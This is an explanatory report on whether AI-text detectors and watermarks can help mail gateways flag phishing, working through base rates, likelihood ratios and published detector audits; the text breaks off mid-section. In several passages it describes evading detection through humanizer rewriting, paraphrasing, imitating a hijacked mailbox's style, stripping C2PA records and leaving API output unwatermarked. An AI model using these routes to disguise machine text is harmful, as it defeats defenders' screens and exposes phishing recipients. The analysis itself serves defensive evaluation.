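# Screening for security threats with AI-text provenance signals: base rates and precision

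## What provenance signals are and how a security screen would use them

Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write or polish a great deal of ordinary correspondence. Criminals also use them to write phishing messages, which imitate a trusted sender to steal passwords or money. A provenance signal is any evidence about whether a text came from a language model. Because attackers use AI, some security teams look for this evidence in incoming messages and treat signs of AI writing as a hint of danger. The usefulness of that hint depends on the signal's accuracy, how rare attacks are, and how many honest people also write with AI.

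A mail gateway is the software that sits between the internet and an organisation's inboxes. It delivers each incoming message, quarantines it or sends it to a human analyst. A phishing message that gets through can expose an employee's password. But quarantining a harmless invoice can lead to a late payment, and every review takes an analyst's time, so the gateway cannot stop every message that looks slightly odd. Employers that screen job applications, websites that vet new accounts and agencies that sort public comments face similar choices.

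Microsoft (2025) described one such decision in detail. On 18 August 2025 it detected a campaign in which attackers used a small business's hijacked email account to send what looked like a file-sharing notice. The sender and recipient addresses were identical, and the real targets were in the BCC field. The attachment was named to look like a PDF but was an SVG, an image format that can also carry runnable code. Opening it led to a web page with a CAPTCHA and then, Microsoft thinks, very probably to a fake sign-in page. The attackers had encoded their instructions in the file as a long string of business words such as "revenue" and "shares", which a script turned back into code. They also included an invisible business chart as a decoy for anyone who glanced at the file's contents.

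Microsoft suspected that a language model had helped write the code, and asked Security Copilot, its AI assistant for security analysts, to assess it. The assistant rated AI authorship as highly likely, citing wordy function names that ended in random characters, comments in stiff business English, and a structure more elaborate than the job required. This was one AI system's assessment of what was probably another's output, and Microsoft reported no independent confirmation. The filter blocked the campaign because of the self-addressed message, the misleading file name, a redirect to a domain with known links to phishing, and other evidence unrelated to who or what wrote the code.

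### Detectors, watermarks, metadata and provider records

A detector is a program that judges from the wording alone whether a text is AI-written. Commercial detectors return a label. According to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero labels texts "AI", "Mixed" or "Human" with low, medium or high confidence, while Pangram uses similar labels without a confidence level for the whole document. A gateway can run a detector on any message without the cooperation of the company whose model wrote the text, but detection works only if human and machine prose differ enough. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, shows that when human and AI texts are equally common, even the best possible detector has an average error rate equal to half the overlap between the two distributions of texts.

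A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model puts into its word choices so that a matching test can find it. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several tokens would do equally well. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), a sentence about cold weather could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A random number normally settles the choice, but a watermarked model uses a secret key and the few preceding words instead. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes. The model draws several candidate tokens, the key assigns each a number, and a knockout tournament favours those with high numbers. Someone with the key can later recompute the numbers for a whole passage and check whether their average is higher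 than chance would produce.

That test needs a fairly long passage in which the model had some choice of words. The model has no real choice about what follows "2 + 2 =", and much computer code is nearly as constrained. Editing also weakens the pattern. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detection rate for OpenAI's watermark on 200-token passages is about 80% before such edits and 17% after them.

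The larger obstacle for a gateway is that the key belongs to the provider. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024. Other providers followed because Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires them to mark AI output, including text, in machine-readable form. The duty began on 2 August 2026, or 2 December for systems already on the market. The European Commission counts about 190 signatories to a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) summarises the code as requiring a watermark in free-form text of more than 200 tokens but not in very short text. Two hundred tokens is roughly 150 English words, and file-sharing notices are often shorter.

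Few gateways could run the test on longer messages either, because access to detection is limited. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a detection service in private preview, open to regulators, police, media, researchers and similar bodies, and to companies that must check their own Claude output. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, from October 2026, calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations" and offers access to researchers first. Access may become easier, as the code requires providers to make their watermark detection interoperable by 2 February 2027, for instance through a shared service, so that a checker need not run each company's test separately.

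Metadata is information attached to a file, separate from its wording. The code asks for a signed and time-stamped record of AI origin. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, notes that only one technology, C2PA, fits this description. Camera makers and photo editors also use this standard. Any C2PA-aware program can read the record, so a gateway needs no secret key. The check works only on files, because free-form text cannot carry metadata, and only if the record is still intact when the file reaches the gateway. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, format changes and screenshots among the things that destroy the record. Claude now attaches such records to SVG files, the format of the August 2025 attachment, but an attacker could remove the record by pasting the SVG code into a new file.

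A provider can also log what its models write and compare a suspect text with the log. This works without any pattern in the text, but the provider must store its output, maintain a searchable registry and answer outsiders' queries, and a text may no longer match if someone has reworked it. The EU code makes logging optional. The law firm PLMJ reports that the code regards logging as more suitable for text and fingerprinting (matching a file against a stored description of its content) as more suitable for sound and images, but considers neither sufficient alone.

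### Whether AI wrote a message and whether it is malicious

All of this evidence bears on whether a text was written with AI, but a mail gateway has to decide whether a message is malicious. Schnell describes a similar gap in the classroom. An instructor who notices that a text statistically resembles machine prose still has to infer that a model was the source, that a particular student used it, and that the student broke the rules, and each inference needs its own evidence. In a course that bans AI, using it is itself the offence, but no comparable rule governs email. A salesperson can legitimately draft an offer with Claude, and a fraudster may type every word by hand. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) makes the same point about image and video detectors, noting that a positive result "says little about source or intent".

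Provenance signals often leave it unclear whether AI wrote a text. A watermark cannot distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that Claude heavily edited, and Anthropic notes that Claude's translations also carry the mark. An honest supplier who writes a letter in Polish and has Claude translate it into English would send a marked message.

If attackers rely on language models, the models may leave traces that a filter can learn to detect. Microsoft caught the August 2025 campaign by other means, but wrote that verbose names and redundant logic could become detection signals. Luke Wescott, of the email-security company Sublime, set out to show how hard it is to find malicious mail from AI traces, but ended up with a more favourable view of the approach. The hidden code of one scam email contained comments such as "Styles removed as requested", apparently left over from the attacker's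 exchange with a chatbot. Some phishing templates highlighted the word "Google" in yellow. Wescott guesses that the attacker had searched a mailbox for the word, taken a screenshot with the search highlighting still on it, and asked a model to copy the picture.

Wescott does not report how often harmless mail carries the same traces, and a screen's usefulness depends on that rate. He concedes that most AI-generated content is harmless, that placeholders such as "[Your Name]" cause frequent false positives, and that any given quirk may vanish within weeks or months. Some of his best examples also incriminate the sender for reasons other than AI use. One comment told the sender to replace a test address "before sending to live targets", which would be damning even if a person had written it. His sample search therefore flags a message only if it shows at least two of the traces and a separate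 classifier judges its text to be an attempt to steal credentials.

### Sensitivity, false-positive rate, prevalence and precision

Schnell imagines 10,000 student essays and a detector that flags 95% of the AI-written ones and 5% of the human-written ones. The 95% is the detector's *sensitivity*, the share of true cases that it flags. The 5% is its *false-positive rate*, the share of non-cases that it flags. Both rates describe how the detector behaves when the origin of an essay is already known. An instructor looking at a flagged essay doesn't know its origin, so she wants the *precision*, also called the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged essays that really are AI-written. To calculate it, she also needs the *prevalence*, or base rate, which is the share of true cases among all the essays.

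| Of 10,000 essays | If 1% are AI-written | If half are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 100 | 5,000 |
| AI-written and flagged (95%) | 95 | 4,750 |
| Human-written | 9,900 | 5,000 |
| Human-written and flagged (5%) | 495 | 250 |
| All flagged | 590 | 5,000 |
| Precision | about 16% | 95% |

The detector is the same in both columns. It catches nearly all AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. When AI-written essays are rare, the wrongly flagged essays outnumber the correctly flagged ones, and roughly five in six flags fall on innocent students.

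People often mistake a test's sensitivity for the probability that a positive result is correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives a standard example from medicine, a mammogram with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate in a population where 1% of women have breast cancer. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have the disease, yet people, including physicians, often put the figure at 80%.

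Bayes' rule turns the counting into a formula:

precision = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate]

The numerator is the share of all items that are flagged true cases. The denominator adds the share that are flagged non-cases. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* applies the formula to a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, again at 1% prevalence, and gets a precision of about 48%. This detector's false-positive rate is a fifth of Schnell's figure, and its precision is three times as high despite the slightly lower sensitivity, but more than half of its flags are still wrong.

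The same rule is often handier in odds, which compare the number of true cases with the number of non-cases. Before any test, a prevalence of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. A flag multiplies those odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate:

odds after the flag = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Schnell's detector has a likelihood ratio of 95 ÷ 5 = 19, so a flag multiplies the odds that an essay is AI-written by 19. Odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99, and 19 out of 118 is again about 16%. If half of the essays are AI-written, odds of 1 to 1 become 19 to 1, or 95%. This form keeps the test separate from the population, so a team that moves a detector to another stream of text can keep the likelihood ratio and change only the starting odds, provided the detector behaves the same way on the new texts.

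Odds also help in interpreting the percentages that some detectors display. A score of "95% AI" may not be a probability; Schnell points out that it could be a rescaled model score, or the share of sentences that look AI-written. If it is a true probability, and the developer calibrated it on equal numbers of human and AI texts, it means odds of 19 to 1. In a stream where 1% of the texts are AI-written, the same evidence supports a probability of about 16%.

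For a mail gateway, prevalence is the share of all mail that is malicious, and precision is the share of flagged messages that are malicious. A harmless newsletter drafted with Claude counts as a false alarm if flagged, even though the detector is right about Claude. Schnell's ratio of 19 measures only evidence of AI authorship. For the gateway, the relevant ratio is the rate at which it flags malicious messages divided by the rate at which it flags harmless ones. That ratio can be close to 1 even with an excellent detector if honest senders use AI about as much as attackers do.

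## How accurately the signals identify AI-written text

A provenance signal can help a mail gateway only if it distinguishes AI-written from human-written text. It can fail by flagging text that a person wrote or by missing text that a model wrote. Two independent tests measured both kinds of error for three commercial detectors.

### Two tests of commercial detectors

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026. To collect human writing, it had a coding agent pick 99 well-known authors, a third each of bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, and copy five passages of about 500 words from each, 495 in all. Every passage dates from before 2022, and ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so it is very unlikely that a language model wrote any of them.

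Epoch generated the AI text with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model read five passages by one author and wrote a new piece in the same style, on a subject it chose. Epoch then reduced that subject to a plain request of a few words, such as one for a story about a missing dog, and the same model wrote a second piece from the request alone. With 99 authors and three models, this gave 297 passages of each kind. Epoch removed titles and headings, which might have revealed the source, and used each detector's verdict at its default setting. Epoch counted a "Mixed" verdict on an AI passage as a miss, because a model had written all of it.

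| Errors in Epoch's test | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text flagged as AI | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| AI text from a plain request, missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) |
| AI text imitating an author, missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Imitations missed: fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitations missed: blogs | 4% | 6% | 19% |
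| Imitations missed: scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false flags were on fiction, and it flagged one in ten human-written fiction passages. All three products had the most misses on scientific writing, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific pieces that Gemini wrote in an author's style. Counting a "Mixed" result as a detection would lower the overall miss rate on imitations of an author's style to 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero.

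The imitation result matters for security because an attacker can easily use the same method. Someone who has broken into a mailbox can show a model plenty of the owner's real emails. Epoch did not test other forms of evasion, such as paraphrasing software or editing by hand.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), the larger and older test by a year, examined the same three products and RoBERTa, a free detector trained on the output of the early model GPT-2. The two University of Chicago economists collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020: news articles, blog posts, novel excerpts, résumés, and reviews of restaurants and Amazon products. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart of similar length to every passage.

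Each detector gives a text a score between 0 and 1, and the user picks the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. Raising the threshold produces fewer false flags but more misses. At a threshold of 0.5, RoBERTa flagged 95% of the human-written passages, which makes it useless here. The commercial detectors did far better.

| Errors in the Chicago audit | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
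|---|---|---|---|
| Human text flagged, threshold 0.5 | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| AI text missed, threshold 0.5 (range over models) | 1.3–2.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 2.7–37% |
| Human text under 50 words, flagged (range over genres) | 0–2.5% | 0–3.3% | refused some texts |
| AI text under 50 words, missed (range over genres and models) | 0–22% | 0–44% | refused some texts |
| AI text missed after a "humanizer" rewrote it | 0–5% | 26–77% | 2–21% |

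The highest miss rates on short texts were for news items. The audit seems to have had only nine of these per model, since every rate is a multiple of one ninth. In the other genres, Pangram missed at most 7% of short AI texts and GPTZero at most 20%. The "humanizer" was StealthGPT, a commercial program that rewrites AI text to get it past detectors. In most genres it got text past GPTZero about half the time or more, but it barely affected Pangram.

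Jabarian and Imas also computed the threshold that best separated human from AI text in each genre. For Pangram it was about 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. Error rates at these thresholds make a detector look somewhat more accurate than it is, because they were measured on the same passages used to choose the threshold. An organisation that wanted to tune the threshold for its own mail gateway would need a large collection of its own mail with known authorship, and few have one.

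False positive rates differed between the Epoch and Chicago tests. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 10% of the human-written fiction in Epoch's test but about 0.3% of the Chicago novels, which were written before 2000. GPTZero wrongly flagged no human text in Epoch's test and 0.7% in Chicago's. The texts differed, and makers update their detectors without notice, so an error rate applies only to the version and type of writing tested.

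### What zero errors in 495 passages proves

Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of Epoch's human passages, but their true false-positive rates may still be above zero. If a detector wrongly flags a share p of all human texts like these, the chance that it flags none of 495 independent passages is (1 − p)^495. That chance is 61% when p is 0.1% and falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%. Any higher rate would make zero flags even less likely, so 0.6% is the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate.

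When a detector makes no errors on n passages, the bound is about 3 ÷ n (the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded). For 495 passages, it is about 0.6%, or 6,000 wrong flags per million human-written messages. Pangram made no errors on the 1,992 Chicago passages, which gives a tighter bound of 0.15%, or 1,500 wrong flags per million.

Even the 0.6% bound may be too low, because Epoch took five passages from each author. If an author's style determines whether a detector flags all five or none, the test amounts to only 99 independent trials, and the bound rises to 3%. The correct bound is somewhere between the two.

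To show that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one human text in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 human passages with no errors. Jabarian and Imas capped the false positive rate at one in 10,000 and reported that Pangram still missed only 1–2% of AI text. But their collection of 1,992 passages was too small to check that cap. At that setting they measured a false positive rate of 0.05%, which is one passage.

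### Why email is harder than test passages

The bound also applies only to text like that in the test, and most email is unlike 500 words of a well-known author's edited prose. Egress, an email-security company, found in 2023 that 44.9% of phishing emails had fewer than 250 characters, roughly 40 words, and that another 26.5% had fewer than 500. Many detectors needed at least 250 characters to work at all. BetaNews' *Most AI detectors can't tell* misreported the total of 71.4% as the share of detectors that fail, when it is the share of emails too short for reliable detection. There seems to be no newer public count. Phishing emails may have grown longer since then, because language models write long messages as easily as short ones. The Chicago results for texts under 50 words are the closest thing to a test on emails this short, but they include only about 160 human-written passages.

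Templated messages can cause false alarms in bursts. If a company sends the same order confirmation to thousands of customers, a detector that wrongly flags the wording will flag every copy. An average false-alarm rate measured on separately written passages does not predict these bursts. Formulaic writing does not always cause errors, since Pangram and GPTZero made none on the Chicago résumés, but those averaged about 800 words, many times the length of an order confirmation.

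Replies are also hard to score because a two-line answer often sits above a long quoted thread. A score for the whole message mostly reflects other people's words, but if the gateway removes the quoted thread first, the detector has only two lines to score.

Both tests also compared text that a person wrote alone with text that a model wrote alone, but much real correspondence falls in between. Schnell describes a writer who asks a model only to fix the grammar, another who takes an outline from a model and writes every sentence, and a third who gets a full draft from a model and rewrites each paragraph. Whether a flag on any of these is an error depends on what counts as AI-written. Jabarian and Imas suggest a strict threshold when light help, such as Grammarly's corrections, is acceptable, though it misses more AI-written text. Neither test measured how often the detectors flag a human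 draft that a model polished, so a gateway's operator has to measure that on its own mail.

AI-text detectors may falsely flag people who write in a second language more often. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays written by non-native speakers. The average false-positive rate was 61.3%, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 essays. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, so AI help made the essays look more human. Those detectors, now long out of date, relied partly on how predictable the words were, and writers with a limited vocabulary tend to use more predictable words. Schnell contrasts this with a study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors specifically for essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and found near-perfect accuracy and no disadvantage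 for non-native speakers. Neither study included business email.

### The overlap limit

A better detector would make fewer of these errors, but no detector can avoid them all, because a person and a model can write the same text, such as "Please find the invoice attached". To derive the minimum error rate, Schnell assumes that a human source produces text x with probability P_H(x), that an AI source produces it with probability P_A(x), and that the two sources are equally common. An ideal detector uses both probabilities and always picks the likelier source. It is wrong whenever the less likely source produced the text, so each text x adds half of the smaller probability to its error rate.

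The smaller probabilities, added up over all possible texts, make up the overlap of the two sources. One minus the overlap is the *total variation distance*, or TV. It is 0 if people and models write every text equally often and 1 if they never write the same text. This gives

lowest possible average error = ½ × (1 − TV)

Suppose only three emails are possible. People write them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and a model writes them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. The smaller percentages for each email are 10%, 30% and 10%, which add up to an overlap of 50%. The total variation distance (TV) is therefore 0.5, and the best possible detector is wrong a quarter of the time if people and the model write equally many emails.

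TV also limits what changing the threshold can achieve, because a detector's sensitivity can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. Catching 90% of AI text while flagging 0.1% of human text requires a TV of at least 0.899. Epoch's results suggest that this is realistic for 500-word passages from plain requests, where Pangram missed no AI text and flagged no human text. For imitations of scientific prose, Pangram caught 75% and flagged no human text, which suggests a TV of at least roughly 0.75. The TV could be higher, since a better detector might catch some of the text that Pangram missed.

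Longer texts are usually easier to classify. If the sender in the toy example writes two emails independently and the detector sees both, the overlap shrinks from 50% to 35% and the lowest possible error from 25% to 17.5%. Extra text never makes an ideal detector less accurate, because the detector can ignore it. But Schnell points out that extra text may not help, and that the formula does not guarantee that the error shrinks to zero as texts grow. For example, a standard confidentiality notice lengthens an email without adding evidence about who wrote the rest. Paraphrasing can make AI text much harder to detect, as Schnell notes, citing experiments by Sadasivan and colleagues.

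### How a watermark test works

A watermark partly overcomes this limit by changing how the model writes, so that its text differs from human text in a way that only someone with the key can detect. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the version that is easiest to follow. Its test has four steps.

1. At each position in the text, the key and the preceding words divide the vocabulary into favoured ("green") words and the rest. The model leaned towards green words when it wrote, and the tester uses the same key to repeat the division.
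2. The tester counts the green tokens, g, among all T tokens.
3. The tester compares g with what unmarked text would contain. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, the expected count is γT, and chance typically moves it by √(γ(1 − γ)T), the standard deviation. The *z-score* is the surplus measured in standard deviations: z = (g − γT) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ)T).
4. The tester flags the text if z exceeds a threshold chosen beforehand.

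In the paper's example, a quarter of the vocabulary is green, so a 36-token passage would contain 9 green tokens on average by chance. The passage contains 28. The standard deviation is 2.6, which gives a z of 7.3, and chance would produce such a count less than once in a billion passages. The SynthID-Text test averages numbers instead of counting green tokens, but the reasoning is the same.

The false-positive rate can be calculated from the threshold, without testing on human writing. A person who doesn't know the key uses green words only by chance, whatever their style or native language. For this reason, Nemecek and colleagues argue that the finding about non-native speakers does not carry over to watermarks. A threshold of 2.33 flags about 1% of unmarked texts, and a threshold of 4 flags about 3 in 100,000. The calculation assumes that each token is an independent draw. But a repeated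 phrase gets the same result each time, so an email that repeats one line many times can score high by chance.

The test is weaker on short texts because a small surplus of green words is hard to tell from chance. Suppose half of the vocabulary is green, a watermarked text uses green words 60% of the time, and the tester accepts a false positive rate of 1%.

| Length in tokens | Green tokens expected by chance | Typical count in marked text | z | Marked texts caught |
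|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 1.4 | about 18% |
| 100 | 50 | 60 | 2.0 | about 37% |
| 200 | 100 | 120 | 2.8 | about 70% |
| 400 | 200 | 240 | 4.0 | about 96% |

Longer texts are easier to recognise because the surplus of marked tokens grows in proportion to the length, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. Rewriting makes recognition harder. If half of the tokens in a 200-token text lose their mark, the surplus drops from 20 to 10, and the text is as hard to recognise as an untouched one of 50 tokens. Changing one word can also remove the mark from later words, because the division of the vocabulary at each position depends on the words before it. If it depends on the previous four, a position keeps its mark only when all five words survive. Random changes to 10% of the words then leave 59% of positions intact, and changes to 25% leave 24%.

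### Error rates of the watermarks in use

OpenAI has published detection rates for textGrain, the watermark it introduced in October 2026. At a target of 1% false positives, the rate is 80% for unedited 200-token passages on psychology, and Rijo reports that it rises to about 95% at 400 tokens. The rate for mathematics is substantially lower. 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a report in the newspaper China Science Daily, writes that in OpenAI's tests the detection rate for 400-token texts falls from 92% to 66% when testers replace 10% of the words with synonyms, and to 17% when they replace 25%. Those texts are about 300 words long, and the rate for a typical email would presumably be lower. Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's technical paper, told the newspaper that settings tuned on English need retuning for Chinese.

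Part of this weakness comes from textGrain's design. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, studied mathematically how much editing a mark can survive as texts get longer. When the model has a free choice of words throughout, marks from textGrain and two older methods can be detected only if the share of tokens that keep their mark stays above roughly one over the square root of the text's length, or about 5% for 400 tokens. When the wording is more constrained, the older methods still work in cases where no test can find textGrain's mark. These results are about very long texts and don't translate directly into detection rates for a particular email.

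Outsiders cannot run such tests on the watermarks in Gemini or Claude, so Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two freely downloadable models. At a 1% false positive rate, the test detected 39% of 200-token prose passages and 56–59% of 400-token ones. It did little better than chance on computer code. These figures are well below OpenAI's, but the models, subjects and test differ, and Google and Anthropic may use stronger settings.

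*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports worse results for a ready-made SynthID set-up. It recognised only 20% of its own marked texts, returned "uncertain" for 80%, and wrongly flagged 5.4% of unmarked ones. After paraphrasing, it no longer recognised 58 of the 59 texts it had identified. Nemecek and colleagues used the same software toolkit but set the threshold themselves for each text length, using unmarked text from the same models. The false-positive rate can be chosen in advance, but only if the threshold is set correctly.

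Watermarks can sometimes still be detected after paraphrasing. In *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026), the ordinary z-score test caught 42% of marked texts after one round of paraphrasing, at a 1% false-positive rate. A test that combined evidence from separate stretches of the text caught 84%. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* found that after people had thoroughly reworded a text, detecting the mark at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 took 800 tokens on average, or about 600 words, which is long for an email.

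According to Nemecek and colleagues, no provider has published how it calibrates its detector or the detector's error rates across large volumes of text. They add that the calculated false-positive rate applies to text without any watermark. A letter that a person wrote and a model then edited carries a partial watermark, and there are few published figures for such letters. Anthropic says that if Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, there may be too few changes to detect.

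Each provider also has its own key, so a gateway must run several tests to recognise AI text in general. Five independent tests, each with a 1% false-positive rate, would together flag almost 5% of unmarked messages. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* says even a 1% rate is unlikely to be good enough for spam detection. A gateway could set stricter thresholds, but it would miss more of the short marked messages.

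Many AI-written texts have no watermark. Rijo reports that OpenAI marks eligible ChatGPT text by default only in the EU, and that the API, through which other programs use its models, leaves the watermark off unless the customer turns it on. A criminal who generates phishing emails through the API can therefore leave them unmarked.

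## From "AI-written" to "malicious": what a flag is worth

Even if a gateway's operators know how often its signal errs on AI-written and human-written text, they still don't know how often a flagged message is an attack, because honest people use AI too. Forensic scientists face a similar problem with DNA. Biedermann and Hicks (2016), in *The Importance of Critically Examining the Level of Propositions*, describe laboratories that report likelihood ratios above 10^20 for whose DNA a trace is, when the court has to decide how the DNA got there. In some rape cases, the accused may not dispute that the DNA is his, and the two accounts differ only on what happened. The same findings were far weaker evidence on that question, and Biedermann and Hicks warn against treating the likelihood ratios for the two questions as equivalent.

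Sometimes identifying the source of a trace nearly settles who committed the crime. In an example from European guidelines, investigators find a large fresh bloodstain where a burglar broke in, and the suspect says he has never been there. Nobody doubts that the burglar left the blood, so if it is the suspect's, he is almost certainly the burglar. AI writing would be this kind of evidence of malice only if honest senders hardly ever used AI.

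### The two-layer formula

Four quantities determine what a flag is worth:

- *t*, the flag rate on AI-written text
- *f*, the flag rate on human-written text
- *b*, the benign AI share, meaning the share of harmless messages that are AI-written
- *m*, the malicious AI share, meaning the share of malicious messages that are AI-written

Take 1,000 harmless messages, with b at 20%. A model wrote 200 of them and people wrote 800. A signal with t = 95% and f = 0.1% flags 190 of the 200 and, on average, 0.8 of the 800, so the benign flag rate is 19.08%. If m is 80%, the same signal flags 760 of the 800 AI-written messages among 1,000 malicious ones, and 0.2 of the 200 that people wrote, or 76.02% in all. In symbols:

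benign flag rate = bt + (1 − b)f

malicious flag rate = mt + (1 − m)f

likelihood ratio = [mt + (1 − m)f] ÷ [bt + (1 − b)f]

In the example, the ratio is 76.02 ÷ 19.08, or about 4. The same flag multiplies the odds that a model wrote the message by t ÷ f, which is 950.

Subtracting 1 from the likelihood ratio and simplifying gives a useful form:

likelihood ratio − 1 = (m − b)(t − f) ÷ benign flag rate

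Any signal that works at all has t greater than f, so the ratio is above 1 when m is greater than b and below 1 when m is less than b. The email-security company Barracuda asked in *The email Turing Test* (2024) whether AI-generated text is more likely than human-written text to be spam or phishing. It is if attackers use AI for a larger share of their messages than honest senders do. If both use it for the same share, the ratio is exactly 1, and a flag from even a perfect detector doesn't change the probability that a message is malicious.

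The ratio doesn't depend on how common attacks are, but it depends on b. When a supplier's sales team starts drafting its emails with Claude, the ratio falls at every gateway that receives them, even though the attackers and the detector haven't changed.

### The m/b ceiling

If the signal never flags human text, f is 0 and the formula reduces to mt ÷ bt. The t cancels, leaving

likelihood ratio = m ÷ b

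A watermark test that has no false positives but finds only half of all AI-written messages has the same ratio as one that finds them all, though it flags fewer attacks. Since m cannot exceed 100%, the ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ b. If honest senders use AI for 20% of their messages, a flag multiplies the odds of an attack by at most 5, even if every attacker uses AI. If they use it for 60%, the limit is 1.67.

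When m is greater than b, people write a larger share of the harmless mail than of the malicious mail. Wrong flags on human text therefore fall mostly on harmless messages and pull the ratio down towards 1. A better detector brings the ratio closer to m ÷ b but never past it.

Running two detectors is one way to lower f. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested two free detectors on English web pages from before 2022, when any flag was almost certainly a mistake. Open Pangram, released by the company behind Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5% of the pages. Binoculars, which compares how predictable a text is to two related language models, wrongly flagged 3.0%. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the 1.77 million pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were independent. A gateway that acted only when both detectors agreed would therefore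 have an f of about 0.3%. On a benchmark of AI-generated text, each detector caught about 72% of the texts, and 58% were caught by both.

With b at 20% and m at 80%, the ratio cannot exceed 4. Open Pangram alone would flag 585 of every 1,000 malicious messages and 180 of every 1,000 harmless ones, a ratio of 3.25. Requiring both detectors to flag a message would reduce those counts to 463 and 118 and raise the ratio to 3.9. The gateway would then miss about a fifth of the attacks that Open Pangram alone would flag, and nearly all of the remaining false alarms would be harmless messages that the detectors had correctly identified as AI-written.

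This separates two objections that often appear together. The first is that detection becomes harder as models write more like people, a theoretical result by Sadasivan and colleagues that Wescott cites. This affects t and f, and better detectors or watermarks might reduce the problem. The second, which Wescott also mentions, is that marketers, salespeople and many others use AI for harmless mail. This affects b, and it would remain a problem even if detection became perfect.

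### One million messages

Suppose a gateway receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are malicious. The signal again has t = 95% and f = 0.1%, and attackers use AI for 80% of their messages. The gateway therefore flags 760 malicious messages whatever honest senders do. The table shows how the number of other flags changes as b rises. All of these values are assumptions chosen to show the pattern.

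| Benign AI share (b) | Harmless messages flagged | Flagged messages that are malicious (precision) | Likelihood ratio | Flagged messages that are AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 999 | 43% | 760 | 43% |
| 2% | 19,960 | 3.7% | 38 | 95% |
| 20% | 190,609 | 0.40% | 4.0 | 99.6% |
| 60% | 569,830 | 0.13% | 1.3 | 99.93% |
| 90% | 854,245 | 0.09% | 0.89 | 99.99% |

A flag loses most of its value while honest AI use is still rare. If honest senders go from never using AI to using it for one message in fifty, the number of flagged harmless messages grows twentyfold. For half of the flags to be attacks at this prevalence, the likelihood ratio would have to be 999. Even if the detector never flagged human-written text (f = 0), at most 0.08% of honest messages (b), or one in 1,250, could then be AI-written.

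A better detector helps only in the top row, where b is 0. Reducing f from 0.1% to 0.01% there raises precision from 43% to 88%. If b is 20%, even reducing f to zero removes only 799 of the 190,609 harmless messages flagged, and precision stays at 0.40%.

The two precision columns move in opposite directions as AI use spreads. A flag becomes better evidence of AI writing, as in Schnell's essay example, but worse evidence of malice, because each honest sender who takes up AI adds harmless messages to the flagged pile. At b = 20%, a vendor could truthfully advertise that 99.6% of its flags fall on AI-written text, even though 99.6% of the flagged messages are harmless.

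In the bottom row the ratio is below 1. *An Investigation into Compound Likelihood Ratios for Forensic DNA Mixtures* explains that in forensic work a ratio below 1 supports the alternative proposition, which here is that the message is harmless. A flag lowers the chance that a message is malicious from 0.1% to 0.089%, because honest senders use AI for 90% of their messages and attackers for only 80%. Among the messages without a flag, 240 of about 145,000 are malicious, or 0.17%. An analyst who reviewed only flagged mail would be looking at the safer part of the inbox, though the difference is too small to justify letting flagged mail through unchecked.

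### If attackers and honest senders trip the signal differently

The formula so far assumes that the signal catches AI writing equally often whether the message is malicious or harmless. If it doesn't, each group needs its own t. With no wrong flags on human text,

likelihood ratio = (m ÷ b) × (t for malicious messages ÷ t for harmless messages)

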